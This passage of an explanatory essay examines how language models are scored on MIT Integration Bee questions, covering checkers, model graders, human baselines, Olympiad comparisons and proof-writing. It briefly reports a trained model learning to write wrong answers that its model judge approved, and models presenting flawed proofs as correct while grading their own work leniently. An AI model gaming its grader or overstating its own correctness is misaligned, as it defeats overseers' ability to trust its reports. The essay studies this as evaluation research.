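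The 1 percent tolerance leaves a gap that those filters don't close. Question 2 of the 2026 qualifier is

$$\int e^{2026e^x+x}\,dx=\frac{e^{2026e^x}}{2026}.$$

Suppose a model writes 2025 in the denominator, perhaps because it was trained on the previous year's paper. The derivative of its answer is then 2026/2025 times the function in the question, or about 0.05 percent too large everywhere. The check would accept this answer however many points it sampled, although the answer would score zero at the Bee. For $x$ above about $-1$ the values overflow ordinary computer arithmetic, but the program would then draw new points.

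Correct answers can also fail. The formula $2\sqrt{\cosh x-1}$, which CCSU accepted, passes only if all five random points are positive, a chance of about 1 in 32. The 2025 qualifier, on which *LADDER* tested its model, has at least two questions that need special handling. Question 3 contains the cube root of an expression that is negative for half the values of $x$, and much mathematical software returns a complex number for the cube root of a negative number. The function in question 19 is zero for every $x$, and a percentage difference from zero is undefined.

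Stricter settings fix some of these problems. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* detects duplicate formulas by evaluating them at 60 random points with 50-digit precision and comparing the first ten significant figures. A verifier with these settings would catch the slip with 2025. But the paper draws $x$ only from 0.2 to 5, where the half-right formula $2\sqrt{\cosh x-1}$ is correct, so the verifier would always accept that formula.

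*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) combines the methods. Its checker differentiates the answer and starts with a quick test of whether the derivative and the original function have the same structure. It then compares the two numerically at random points, and finally tries to prove symbolically, within a time limit, that they are equal. It accepts an added constant but no other unknown letter. If it cannot parse an answer or runs out of time, it records this separately instead of counting the answer as wrong, so readers can see how many verdicts are missing.

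Li and colleagues also chose questions to suit the checker. They generated 1,000 integrals from five simple families, such as $ae^{bx}$, and kept a question only if SymPy could solve it and SymPy's own answer passed the check. This ensures that at least one correct answer to each question passes. Filtering the Bee's questions this way would change the examination.

### A language model as grader

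A language model can read an answer in almost any notation, which makes it an attractive grader. Gregg used Claude 3 Opus and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the final marking, with the official solutions in the prompt. Gregg checked 25 randomly chosen grades against the key and found 24 correct.

The check covered only 25 of the 3,300 grades and found one error. That is an observed error rate of 4 percent, but the standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 20 percent. A grader that was wrong 15 percent of the time would still make at most one error in a sample of 25 about one time in eleven. The check does make it very unlikely that a third of the grades were wrong. It included only two or three grades from each of the eleven setups, too few to show whether the grader treated all models alike.

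The direction of the errors matters too. If a grader accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, a model with true accuracy $p$ gets the score

$$p(1-b)+(1-p)a .$$

If 10 percent of correct answers are marked wrong and 10 percent of wrong answers are marked correct, a model that answers 58 percent of the integrals correctly scores about 56 percent, while one that answers 20 percent correctly scores 26 percent. Random marking errors of this kind make models look more similar than they are.

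Grading was much less accurate without the key. Gregg also had each of the eleven setups judge all the answers unaided, and their verdicts matched the final grades between 39 and 60 percent of the time. About 62 percent of the answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have been more accurate than any of the setups. Claude 3 Haiku approved 1,994 of the wrong answers, about 98 percent, and rated its confidence at 9.4 out of 10 on average. Gregg's prompt allowed only a verdict and a confidence level, with no working, so these results are weak evidence about current reasoning models, which can differentiate an answer before judging it.

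Simonds and colleagues got better results from models that judged without an answer key. On simple integrals, Qwen 2.5 7B wrongly accepted about 10 percent of bad answers and wrongly rejected about 10 percent of good ones. Some of the answers counted as wrongly accepted were probably correct, but the formal checker could not parse them. In training for the Bee, they replaced *LADDER*'s numerical check with GPT-4o as judge. The same starting model's score rose from 50 to 67 percent, whereas it had reached 73 percent in *LADDER*. They stopped the run because of cost while the score was still rising.

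A grader that makes few errors on ordinary answers may make more once a model trains against it. In the same paper, Simonds and colleagues trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle, with a second copy of the model as judge, and tried four instructions for the judge. At first the judge caught nearly all wrong answers with every instruction. The model then learned to write wrong answers that the judge approved with every instruction except the most explicit one.

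### Definite integrals and calculators

The answer to a definite integral can't be checked by differentiating it, because it is a number. *INTEGRALBENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored the exact formula, such as $\pi^4/16$, separately from its decimal value on 317 advanced definite integrals. A decimal counted as correct if it was within $10^{-6}$ of the true value. To check the formula, another language model wrote a short program to evaluate it.

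The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 56.15 percent on formulas and 50.16 percent on decimals, taking the best of three tries. It got 38 percent of the formulas and 29 percent of the decimals right on all three tries. According to Tang and colleagues, the most common failure was a correct formula with a wrong decimal, so the models could often derive an answer that they could not evaluate. Their description of the marking is ambiguous, though. They describe comparing the formula's value with the model's own decimal, which would pass a wrong formula with a matching wrong decimal. They more likely compared it with the true value, since otherwise a correct formula with a wrong decimal would not have counted as correct.

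A fixed threshold of $10^{-6}$ can let wrong answers pass when the correct answer is very small. The answer to question 9 of the 2025 qualifier is $1/(2025\cdot2026)$, or about $2.4\times10^{-7}$, so an answer of zero would pass.

One of the models in *INTEGRALBENCH* gave the decimal 1.7724538509 and stated that no simple formula existed. The number is $\sqrt\pi$. Someone who recognises it can answer the question without doing any calculus, and the same trick works on much of the Bee. Question 17 of the 2026 qualifier is

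$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-x^2}}{1+e^{2x}}\,dx .$$

The intended solution uses symmetry. The values of $1/(1+e^{2x})$ at $x$ and $-x$ add up to 1, so the integral equals half the area under the bell curve $e^{-x^2}$, or $\sqrt\pi/2$. A computer that adds up thin strips gets 0.8862269, and doubling this gives the familiar digits of $\sqrt\pi$.

Nine of the 20 questions in that qualifier are definite integrals. Five of their answers are 0, 675, 1013, 3/2 and 1,001,000, which anyone can recognize from a decimal value, and another is $\pi/4$. A program can find two others, $\log 2-\tfrac58$ and $\tfrac\pi3-\tfrac{\sqrt3}4$, in moments by searching combinations of common constants. Such a guess is also fairly safe. If a million candidate formulas have values spread evenly over a range of 10, the chance that any of them matches a given ten-decimal number by accident is about 1 in 100,000.

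A model that can run code could thus get close to half of the 2026 qualifier right without finding any antiderivatives, so a score means little unless the researchers report which tools the model had. CCSU bans calculators and sets only indefinite integrals. Piotrowski and Yang likewise left definite integrals out of their benchmark, which removes this shortcut.

Tools can also introduce errors. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes a test in which a tool returned a deliberately wrong value, 156/5, for the integral of $4x^2$ from 1 to 3. With no checking step, the model gave this value as its answer. When the researchers required it to reflect first, it differentiated $\tfrac43x^3$ to confirm the antiderivative, substituted the limits and corrected the answer to 104/3. In a third version, the model could request a fresh review but did not, and it again answered 156/5.

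## Comparing model scores with those of human contestants

Two published accounts disagree about how people scored on the 2025 qualifier. *LADDER* reports that most participants scored 3 to 6 points out of 20, or 15 to 30 percent, and its introduction compares the trained model's 73 percent with that range. The Tech reports an average of 11.37 points, or 57 percent, among the 53 people who took the test. The lowest score that qualified for the tournament was 14, and three contestants had perfect scores.

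If both are right, and "most" means the smallest possible majority, 27 of the 53, then those 27 people had at most 6 points each, or 162 in total. An average of 11.37 implies a total of about 603, which leaves at least 441 for the other 26. Sixteen of those 26 qualified. Even if the remaining ten all had 14 points and were eliminated on a tie-break, the 16 qualifiers would need 301 points, an average of 18.8.

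According to the reported results, the qualifiers scored at most 302 points in total, since three scored 20, at least one scored 14, and the other twelve scored no more than 19 each. The two accounts are therefore compatible, by a margin of one point, if almost nobody scored between 7 and 13 and ten of the eleven people with 14 points did not qualify. If everyone with 14 points qualified, the accounts contradict each other.

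The Tech's figures also imply that the 37 contestants who failed to qualify averaged between 8.1 and 9.8 points, since the qualifiers had at least 242 points in total. Even that average is above the range *LADDER* gives for most participants.

*LADDER*'s unsourced range may describe other years or be someone's impression. The paper's other human figures are also unreliable. In one place it gives the usual qualifying threshold as 73 percent, or 14.6 out of 20, which is impossible on an exam without partial credit. Elsewhere it gives 14 out of 20, which matches The Tech's figure. It also equates 12 points with 73 percent, although 12 out of 20 is 60 percent. The Tech's numbers are the better baseline because they come from a report on the 2025 contest itself.

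With that baseline, the model scores from *LADDER* look like this:

| Points out of 20 | Who or what |
|---|---|
| 20 | Three contestants |
| 18 | 7B model after extra training on the questions it had failed |
| 16 | OpenAI's o1-mini or o1 (versions of *LADDER* differ) |
| 14.6 | 7B model after training on variants, average of three runs |
| 14 | Lowest qualifying score |
| 11.37 | Average contestant |
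| 10 | 7B model before training on variants |
| 8.4 | GPT-4o |
| 8.1 to 9.8 | Average contestant who did not qualify |

The choice of baseline matters most for GPT-4o. Its 42 percent is higher than most contestants' scores by *LADDER*'s figures, but three exam points below average by The Tech's. The trained model's lead over a typical contestant is at least 43 percentage points by *LADDER*'s figures and 16 by The Tech's. Its average score would still have qualified, but a run scoring 13 points would not. With 18 points, it could have placed fourth at best, behind the three contestants with perfect scores.

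The score of 18 is in some doubt. *LADDER* states in an appendix that five questions remained unsolved after all the training, which would make the final score 15, but the appendix prints only two, which fits the reported 90 percent. The figure of five may be left over from the stage before the extra training, when the model was failing between five and six questions per run.

Human results for other years are scarce. In 2012 MIT listed the 16 finalists in order of their performance on the qualifier but gave no scores. No average seems to have appeared for the newer 2026 paper either. The 2025 paper has a human baseline, but it has been online since early 2025, so a current model may have been trained on it.

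### Who takes the test

The 53 contestants were volunteers from MIT, which has over 11,000 students and is unusually strong in mathematics. In *MIT takes top team honors in 86th Putnam Math Competition*, Kwok (2026) reports that MIT students took four of the top five places in the 2025 contest and that MIT won the team prize for the sixth year running. *LADDER* notes that Bee participants often have a background in competitive mathematics.

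The 57 percent average therefore comes from a very strong group, most of whom presumably entered because they like integrals. A model that matches it is probably far better at integration than most people who have passed a calculus course. *LADDER*'s 3 to 6 points might be a decent guess at what ordinary calculus students would score, but the paper makes a different comparison.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, listed the model's scores on dozens of examinations and, for many of them, the corresponding percentile among human candidates. In the best-known result, GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated version of the bar examination, which American lawyers take to qualify.

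Eric Martínez examined that figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). The 90th percentile appeared to come from people who took the examination in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July, and they score lower than candidates in general. Martínez kept OpenAI's score and changed the comparison group:

- Against July candidates, GPT-4 came out below the 69th percentile.
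- Against people taking the examination for the first time, it was at about the 62nd.
- Against people who passed, it was at about the 48th, and only about the 15th on the essays.

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a multiple-choice contest for American school students. This was no better than guessing, although OpenAI placed the score between the 6th and 12th percentiles, which makes GPT-4 sound like a weak contestant. The contest has 25 questions with five options each and gives 6 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a blank. Guessing every answer therefore earns 30 points on average, while a blank paper gets 37.5.

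### Conditions of the test

The Bee and the model tests differ most in their time limits. A contestant has one minute per integral, and the average contestant missed 8.63 of the 20. Contestants probably never reached some of those, or would have solved them with another two minutes. The published average doesn't separate these from wrong answers. *LADDER* mentions no comparable limit for its models. A model with 11 correct answers may therefore be weaker at integration than a student with 11, because the student's score also depends on speed.

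Giving the model 20 minutes wouldn't entirely solve this, because a company can run a thousand copies of a model at once and do far more work in that time than a student can. A time limit for a model means little without a limit on computing power. Letting some students take the test without a time limit might be more informative, as it would show how much of the 43 percent they lose is due to speed.

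The tournament is even less suitable for a comparison. According to The Tech, a question that all contestants get right, or all get wrong, does not affect the standings. A player's result therefore depends on the opponents as well as the integrals. In the 2012 matches, the clock stopped as soon as someone circled an answer, so a fast model could have beaten a better integrator.

Tools are easier to match, provided that researchers report which ones a model had. Students at the Bee work by hand, so their scores are comparable only with those of a model run without tools. A model with a calculator can recognise an exact answer from its decimal value.

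The number of attempts can change a score just as much. In July 2025, after AI companies announced results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao described a hypothetical team of six students whose leader changes the rules in their favour. The leader might give them several days instead of a few hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, allow them calculators and the internet, let them work together, or nudge them when they get stuck. The leader might also submit only the best of the six solutions to each problem, and quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Students who would not win a bronze medal under the normal rules might then win gold.

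The Bee's own figures give an idea of how much pooling can do. The average contestant solves 56.85 percent of the questions. Suppose three such contestants work separately, each has that chance on every question, and their successes are independent. The chance that at least one of them solves a given question is

$$1-(1-0.5685)^3\approx 0.92 ,$$

and the three would score 18.4 out of 20 between them. That is above the 7B model's 18. The estimate is too generous, because some integrals are hard for everybody and contestants will tend to fail on the same ones. But the leader's job would be easy, since differentiating an answer shows whether it is right. The 90 percent score came from many attempts with a checker, and a small team with a checker is a closer human equivalent than a single contestant. The 73 percent score came from single attempts and can stand beside the contestants' average.

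Preparation is harder to judge. Serious contestants practise on old qualifiers, and the 7B model trained on variants of them, so both had seen the style of question before. But the model trained on 9,000 variants, while a diligent student might practise on perhaps a few hundred integrals. Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants integrals solved, but it matters a lot to someone who takes the score as a sign of general mathematical talent, because a student who needed 9,000 practice questions to score 14.6 would not seem especially gifted.

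Finally, contestants and models should answer the same questions and have their answers marked in the same way. Neither is certain for the 2025 qualifier. The roots in the nested-root question differ between *LADDER* and MIT's exam paper, and the people who marked the students' answers did not mark the models' answers. The organisers could easily fix this by copying a model's answers onto ordinary answer sheets and mixing them in with the students' papers. Nobody seems to have tried this at the Bee, but the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has come fairly close.

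### The Olympiad under official grading

Each of the six IMO problems is worth 7 points, and an incomplete proof can earn some of them. Students take two four-and-a-half-hour papers on separate days, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Gold cutoff | Time | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | Two to three days | Two mathematicians, using IMO rules |
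| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | 4.5 hours per paper | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | 4.5 hours per paper | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | 29 | Limited | IMO organisers |

The conditions for AI systems attempting International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems became much closer to the students' between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems took days, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), IMO coordinators graded Gemini's solutions by the criteria they used for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said in a statement quoted by SpaceDaily that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

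OpenAI did not enter the 2025 competition. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the company ran its model on the problems itself, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or tools. OpenAI also chose the graders, former medallists who were qualified to judge the proofs. But the company could have withheld a poor result, which is one reason Tao declined to comment on competition results from companies that had not disclosed their methods beforehand.

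A fair comparison needs more than official grading. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the 2025 models used or whether people had helped them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that Google gave Gemini a curated collection of solutions and hints on how to approach IMO problems. Gemini also pursued several lines of reasoning in parallel. Students also study old solutions and get hints from their coaches, but they can't take the coach's notes into the examination.

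Both 2025 systems solved the first five problems completely and scored zero on the sixth. In *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO*, Epoch AI (2025) argues that this result was less surprising than it seemed. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25 on an informal difficulty scale, and Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. With the same abilities, both systems might have earned full marks if the sixth problem had also been of medium difficulty, or 28 points and silver medals if two problems had been very hard.

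The models available to the public at the time did much worse. Balunovic and colleagues found that the best of them outperformed the top 1 percent of human participants on the competitions in their collection, but scored below 40 percent on the 2025 IMO, or under 17 points, when a bronze medal required 19. People would usually expect a student in the top 1 percent on a final-answer contest to write passable proofs too. For these models, a human percentile on one kind of exam was a poor guide to their results on another.

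### Medals and percentiles

The score that counts as "gold medal level" at the IMO changes every year. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the current rule, under which at most half the contestants normally receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1 to 2 to 3. If half receive medals, about one contestant in twelve, or 8 percent, should get gold. In 2025, 67 of 630 students did, or nearly 11 percent.

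A score on the cutoff also has no single percentile when many students share it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts 35 points at the 92nd percentile, but 67 students scored at least 35 and the other 563, or 89 percent, scored lower. Either figure is defensible, depending on how one counts the students who tied with the models.

The 2026 results show how much can depend on partial credit. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), the cutoffs were 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. In an unofficial test by Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 30 points, which Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) duly announced as a gold medal. Two members of the British team had similar totals:

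| | Problem 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British student, gold | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, unofficial | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| British student, silver | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 26 |

DeepSeek and the silver medallist fully solved the same three problems. DeepSeek finished ahead because it earned 9 points for incomplete work on the others, while the student earned 5. If official graders had deducted two of the model's points for incomplete work, it would have had silver. The table in Cline's post also gives each model's best score, whereas the rules don't allow students to retake the paper and keep the better result.

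Different unofficial tests can disagree by much more than two points. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes the investor Deedy Das, who gave the 2026 problems to four leading models. All four scored 42, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's best score in Cline's test was 35. Both tests used the same problems, so the 7-point difference must come from the prompts, the settings, chance variation between runs or the grading.

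RedNote's perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has better support. The company, known in China as Xiaohongshu, said that it submitted the solutions of its model, dots-note-3.0, to the IMO organisers and that the rules prohibited human intervention. AFP reports that AI companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to return solutions within a set time. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was the smallest of three models in its family. Huawei announced full marks for its own system, Celia, in the same week.

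Only seven of the 666 students scored 42 points, the maximum. A model with a perfect paper therefore scored higher than about 99 percent of a very select group, under conditions far closer to the students' than those of any published test on the Bee. The score can't be used to tell whether the model was better than those seven, because none of them could have scored higher.

### Why keep the human scores

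Although comparisons with people can go wrong in many ways, human scores help readers interpret a model's score, because the same percentage can be a strong result on one exam and a weak one on another. In the Putnam competition, students have six hours to solve 12 problems worth 10 points each, and the median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120. In 2024, a student needed 48 points to rank 100th among 3,988 contestants. That is 40 percent of the available points, slightly less than GPT-4o's share on the 2025 Bee qualifier. It was enough for the top 3 percent at the Putnam, but the same percentage would have been below average on the Bee qualifier.

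Human results also show how much a time limit matters. After the Putnam of December 2025, the company Axiom Math reported that its system AxiomProver had solved eight of the 12 problems by the time the students finished, and the other four over the following days. With full marks for each, eight solutions would earn 80 points, far above the previous year's 48 for 100th place. All 12 would earn 120, a score that only a handful of people have ever achieved. The students had no extra days, so the 80 is the fair comparison with their scores.

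Axiom's proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This removes most doubts about lenient grading, and is stricter than the Putnam's own marking in one respect, since an almost complete proof earns nothing. But the check depends on each problem being translated accurately into Lean, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass.

How closely the conditions must match depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer choosing between a model and a colleague to work out some integrals can ignore most of the differences. If the model is right more often, at a price the engineer will pay, it doesn't matter that it had 100 attempts or a built-in checker, as long as the engineer will have them too. The 90 percent score is relevant for this purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the model is as good at calculus as an MIT student needs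 a much closer match. For the 2025 qualifier, the fairest available figures are 73 percent for the 7B model, 80 percent for OpenAI's reasoning model and 57 percent for the average contestant, although the models had no time limit.

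## What a high score on integrals shows about mathematical reasoning

A language model's score on the Bee can be compared with the scores of computer algebra systems as well as students. These systems have solved integrals by programmed rules since the 1960s, and few people would say that they reason well about mathematics. If they also do well on Bee questions, a high score can't by itself show that a model reasons well.

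### The computer algebra baseline

Abbasi (2023), in *Computer algebra independent integration tests*, ran eight computer algebra systems and ChatGPT 3.5 on 321 integrals from the MIT Integration Bee, collected in a file named "11-MIT". Abbasi names the contest's web page as the source in a newsgroup thread, *fyi, MIT Integration Bee problems added to CAS integration tests* (2023), and number 276 in the file matches the first problem of the 2022 final as posted by MIT. The file includes problems from both the qualifying and tournament rounds.

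| System | Solved out of 321 | Percent | Average seconds per integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 319 | 99 | 0.10 |
| FriCAS | 310 | 97 | 1.28 |
| Maple | 306 | 95 | 0.37 |
| Rubi | 302 | 94 | 0.04 |
| Maxima | 297 | 93 | 0.40 |
| Giac | 294 | 92 | 0.64 |
| MuPAD | 289 | 90 | 0.20 |
| SymPy | 264 | 82 | 2.01 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 46 | 14 | not measured |

These are not quite scores on the Bee. Abbasi's test program handles only indefinite integrals, so it dropped the limits from every definite integral and asked for an antiderivative instead. Four of the resulting questions have no closed form, meaning that no formula built from the functions Abbasi allowed is an antiderivative. A system passed such a question if it returned the integral unevaluated within three minutes, and failed if it ran out of time. One of the four is

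$$\int\frac{dx}{1+(\tan x)^{\sqrt{2020}}} .$$

With limits of 0 and $\pi/2$, this integral has a neat solution. Replacing $x$ by $\pi/2-x$ turns the tangent into its reciprocal, and the function's values at $x$ and $\pi/2-x$ add up to 1. Its average value is therefore one half, and the integral is $\pi/4$. In Abbasi's test, all eight computer algebra systems got credit for returning the integral unevaluated. This rule has little effect on the totals. Without the four questions it applies to, Mathematica would have 315 out of 317 and SymPy 260, and their rounded percentages would be the same.

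Abbasi checked the answers from Mathematica, Rubi and ChatGPT, and assumed that the other systems' answers were right. That assumption is usually safe, but the version of FriCAS in the test had a bug that made it return zero for the integral of $x/\sqrt{1-x^3}$.

ChatGPT answered almost 90 percent of the questions, but most of its answers failed the check. Its score of 14 percent is about half the score Gregg later found for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the qualifiers alone. The tournament questions and the missing limits probably account for much of the difference.

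### How a program integrates

Early programs such as SAINT treated integration as a search through a tree. They applied a method to the integral, which produced one or more new integrals, then applied further methods to those and backed up when a branch failed. SymPy still has a module that works this way. *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) reports that this module explored an average of 25.6 nodes of the tree per integral it solved.

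Moses designed SIN (Symbolic Integrator), the 1967 successor to SAINT, to search much less. SIN first ran a quick test to see whether the integrand was a function of some expression, multiplied by that expression's derivative. In $e^{\sin x}\cos x$, for example, $\cos x$ is the derivative of $\sin x$, so the antiderivative is $e^{\sin x}$. If the test failed, SIN classified the integrand by its form and applied a method made for that form. It used general search only as a last resort. According to Moses, SIN could handle problems almost as hard as those in the larger printed tables of integrals.

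Two years later, Robert Risch published a procedure that uses algebra instead of guesswork to integrate functions that have an elementary antiderivative, meaning one built from powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. The full description is more than 100 pages long, and Ünsal and colleagues write that nobody has implemented all of it. Current systems often include a simplified version.

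Rubi, short for rule-based integrator, uses a very large collection of rules, each matching integrands of a certain form. Its author, Albert Rich, explained in Abbasi's thread that a single broad family of integrands can require hundreds of rules. Rubi's developers test it on more than 72,000 integrals, and Rubi's *Integration Test Problems* records the number of steps Rubi takes for each one.

These methods have blind spots that a student would find odd. In Abbasi's first run, in March 2023, one integral defeated all eight systems:

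$$\int\frac{2018x^{2017}+2017x^{2016}}{x^{4036}+2x^{4035}+x^{4034}+1}\,dx$$

Let $v=x^{2018}+x^{2017}$. The numerator is the derivative of $v$ and the denominator is $v^2+1$, so the answer is $\arctan(x^{2018}+x^{2017})$. A contestant who spots this is done in seconds, but a program that starts by trying to factor the denominator, a polynomial of degree 4036, may never finish.

Definite integrals that split into many pieces can cause similar trouble. Burbery, in *Mathematica vs 2022 MIT Integration Bee Qualifying Exam*, had to raise one of Mathematica's internal limits before it could integrate $x^2-\lfloor x\rfloor\lceil x\rceil$ from 0 to 2022, where the brackets round $x$ down and up to whole numbers. By hand, the integral between any two neighbouring whole numbers is one third, so the total is 2022/3, or 674.

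Rich calls many of the integrals that Rubi fails on "contrived", because anyone can produce them by differentiating a short formula and asking for it back. Rubi leaves these aside in favour of covering whole families of integrands. The Bee uses quite a few of them. Question 7 of the 2025 qualifier is

$$\int\frac{x\log(x)\cos(x)-\sin(x)}{x\log^2(x)}\,dx=\frac{\sin(x)}{\log(x)},$$

which is the quotient rule run backwards. Rubi had failed on the same function, written slightly differently, in Abbasi's 2023 file.

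### Programmed rules and learned ones

Mathematica's score of 319 out of 321 shows that a system can be good at Bee integrals without being good at mathematics in general. Its integration routine, like SAINT, can only integrate, whereas students who integrate well have usually learned a lot of other mathematics along the way.

Unlike Mathematica, a language model has no rules of integration programmed into it by people. If a model trained on general text can integrate, it has learned to do so, and its score is evidence of what such training can achieve. Abbasi made a similar point about ChatGPT, whose 46 correct answers seemed not bad for a system with no integration algorithm.

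But a model can learn to integrate without learning any other mathematics. Ünsal and colleagues trained a tiny model, with about 10 million parameters, on 42.5 million integration steps, most of them derived from SymPy's solutions. The model picks a part of the expression and a rule to apply to it, and a separate program carries out the algebra. On integrals held back from training, it solved 87.3 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the SymPy module that had produced those solutions. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, solved 65.5 percent of a sample from the same set. The tiny model could do nothing but integrate, so its higher score doesn't show that it was better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini.

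How strongly a high score on integrals indicates general mathematical ability depends on how the model acquired the skill. In *LADDER*, a 7B model scored 73 percent after practising with a verifier, which is good evidence that such practice can teach integration. The same score from a general-purpose model with no special practice would be better evidence of broad mathematical ability, though outsiders can seldom check what a commercial model has practised.

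Ünsal and colleagues found that when GPT-4o mini failed, it had usually chosen the right method but made a sign or arithmetic error, while SymPy more often found no answer at all. Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, built a system around this difference. A language model proposes an answer or a way to rewrite the integral, and a computer algebra system checks the proposal. In one of their examples, both the model and the algebra system failed at first, but the model succeeded after $x^3$ was rewritten in powers of $x+2$. Finding a useful rewriting is closer to what people mean by mathematical reasoning than carrying out the steps afterwards, but a score on the Bee combines the two.

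### Routine questions and unusual ideas

Some Bee questions need only patience. Question 9 of the 2026 qualifier is the integral of $x^2\sin x$. The standard method, integration by parts, moves a derivative from one factor to the other. Each use lowers the power of $x$ by one, so two uses are enough:

$$\int x^2\sin x\,dx=-x^2\cos x+\int 2x\cos x\,dx=-x^2\cos x+2x\sin x+2\cos x .$$

Any calculus student who has practised the method can do this, and so can every computer algebra system in the table above. Questions 2, 5, 8, 14 and 19 of the same paper can also be solved with methods from an ordinary calculus course.

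Question 20, the last on the paper, is different:

$$\int_0^{\pi/2}\cos^2\!\left(\frac\pi2\cos^2\!\left(\frac\pi2\cos^2x\right)\right)dx=\frac\pi4$$

Replacing $x$ with $\pi/2-x$ solves this integral, whereas looking for an antiderivative is hopeless. The innermost $\cos^2x$ becomes $\sin^2x$, which is $1-\cos^2x$. If $c=\cos^2x$, the middle layer changes from $\cos^2(\pi c/2)$ to $\cos^2(\pi/2-\pi c/2)$, which equals $\sin^2(\pi c/2)$, or 1 minus its original value. The outer layer changes in the same way, so the function's values at $x$ and $\pi/2-x$ add up to 1. Its average is therefore one half, and the area is half of $\pi/2$, or $\pi/4$.

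Someone who has never seen this symmetry needs insight to find it. But the same symmetry solves the integral with $\sqrt{2020}$ in the exponent, and question 17 of the 2026 paper uses a similar one. A contestant who has worked through old papers will try it almost at once, and so might a model trained on them. A grader cannot tell from the answer $\pi/4$ whether the solver discovered the symmetry or remembered it. Researchers would learn more by reporting scores separately for routine questions and for questions that need an idea, and more still by writing questions whose ideas have not appeared in earlier contests.

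### Final answers and proofs

A correct answer to an indefinite integral needs little further proof, because differentiating it shows that it is correct. Most of mathematics requires a longer argument. The answer to an olympiad problem may be a single number, but proving that no other number works may take two pages. In early 2025, models that were excellent at producing such answers were very poor at writing the proofs.

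Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven reasoning models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The leading models already matched or beat top human contestants on the AIME, one of the competitions through which students qualify for the USAMO. Four experts, all of whom had been on a national team or competed for a place on one, graded the answers, with two marking each problem out of 7.

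A version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems had become public had the best average, 12.6 out of 42 points, or 30 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models available before then, with 10.3 points. Seven of the eleven models scored 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

The graders recorded where each failed solution first went wrong. Faulty logic was the most common cause, and models often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. They also checked a pattern for a few small numbers and then claimed that it always held, which can produce a correct numerical answer but doesn't prove it. Most of the models were good at algebra and arithmetic. The Bee mainly tests those skills, so even a perfect score would have given little indication that the models would fail at proofs.

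Petrov and colleagues suspected that some errors came from training models on final answers. In this training, models learn to put the answer in a box so that a program can find and reward it. On a problem that asked for all whole numbers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly found that every even number qualified, but boxed the number 2 because of confusion over the answer format.

Students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. The exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. Automatic graders didn't reliably catch the false claims. Experts gave the solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini an average of 0.9 points, but o3-mini gave them 19.5 when grading them itself.

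USAMO problems are also much harder than AIME problems, so the drop in scores between the two contests reflects both the greater difficulty and the demand for proof. Petrov and colleagues did not separate these effects. Researchers could do so by taking problems that have a final answer and marking the same solutions twice, once for the answer alone and once for the whole argument.

The strongest models have since closed most of the gap, which was still wide for public models at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98 percent on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report from the MathArena project. A panel of language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. Models still often claimed to prove false statements, a weakness that had only partly improved since 2025.

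Final answers have not been a reliable guide to whether a model can write proofs. In spring 2025, models that failed almost completely at proofs had the same kind of AIME score as models that wrote near-perfect proofs a year later. Only a test of proofs could distinguish them. A high score on integrals still doesn't show whether a small model, or one trained mainly on questions with checkable answers, can write proofs.

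### When the test becomes too easy

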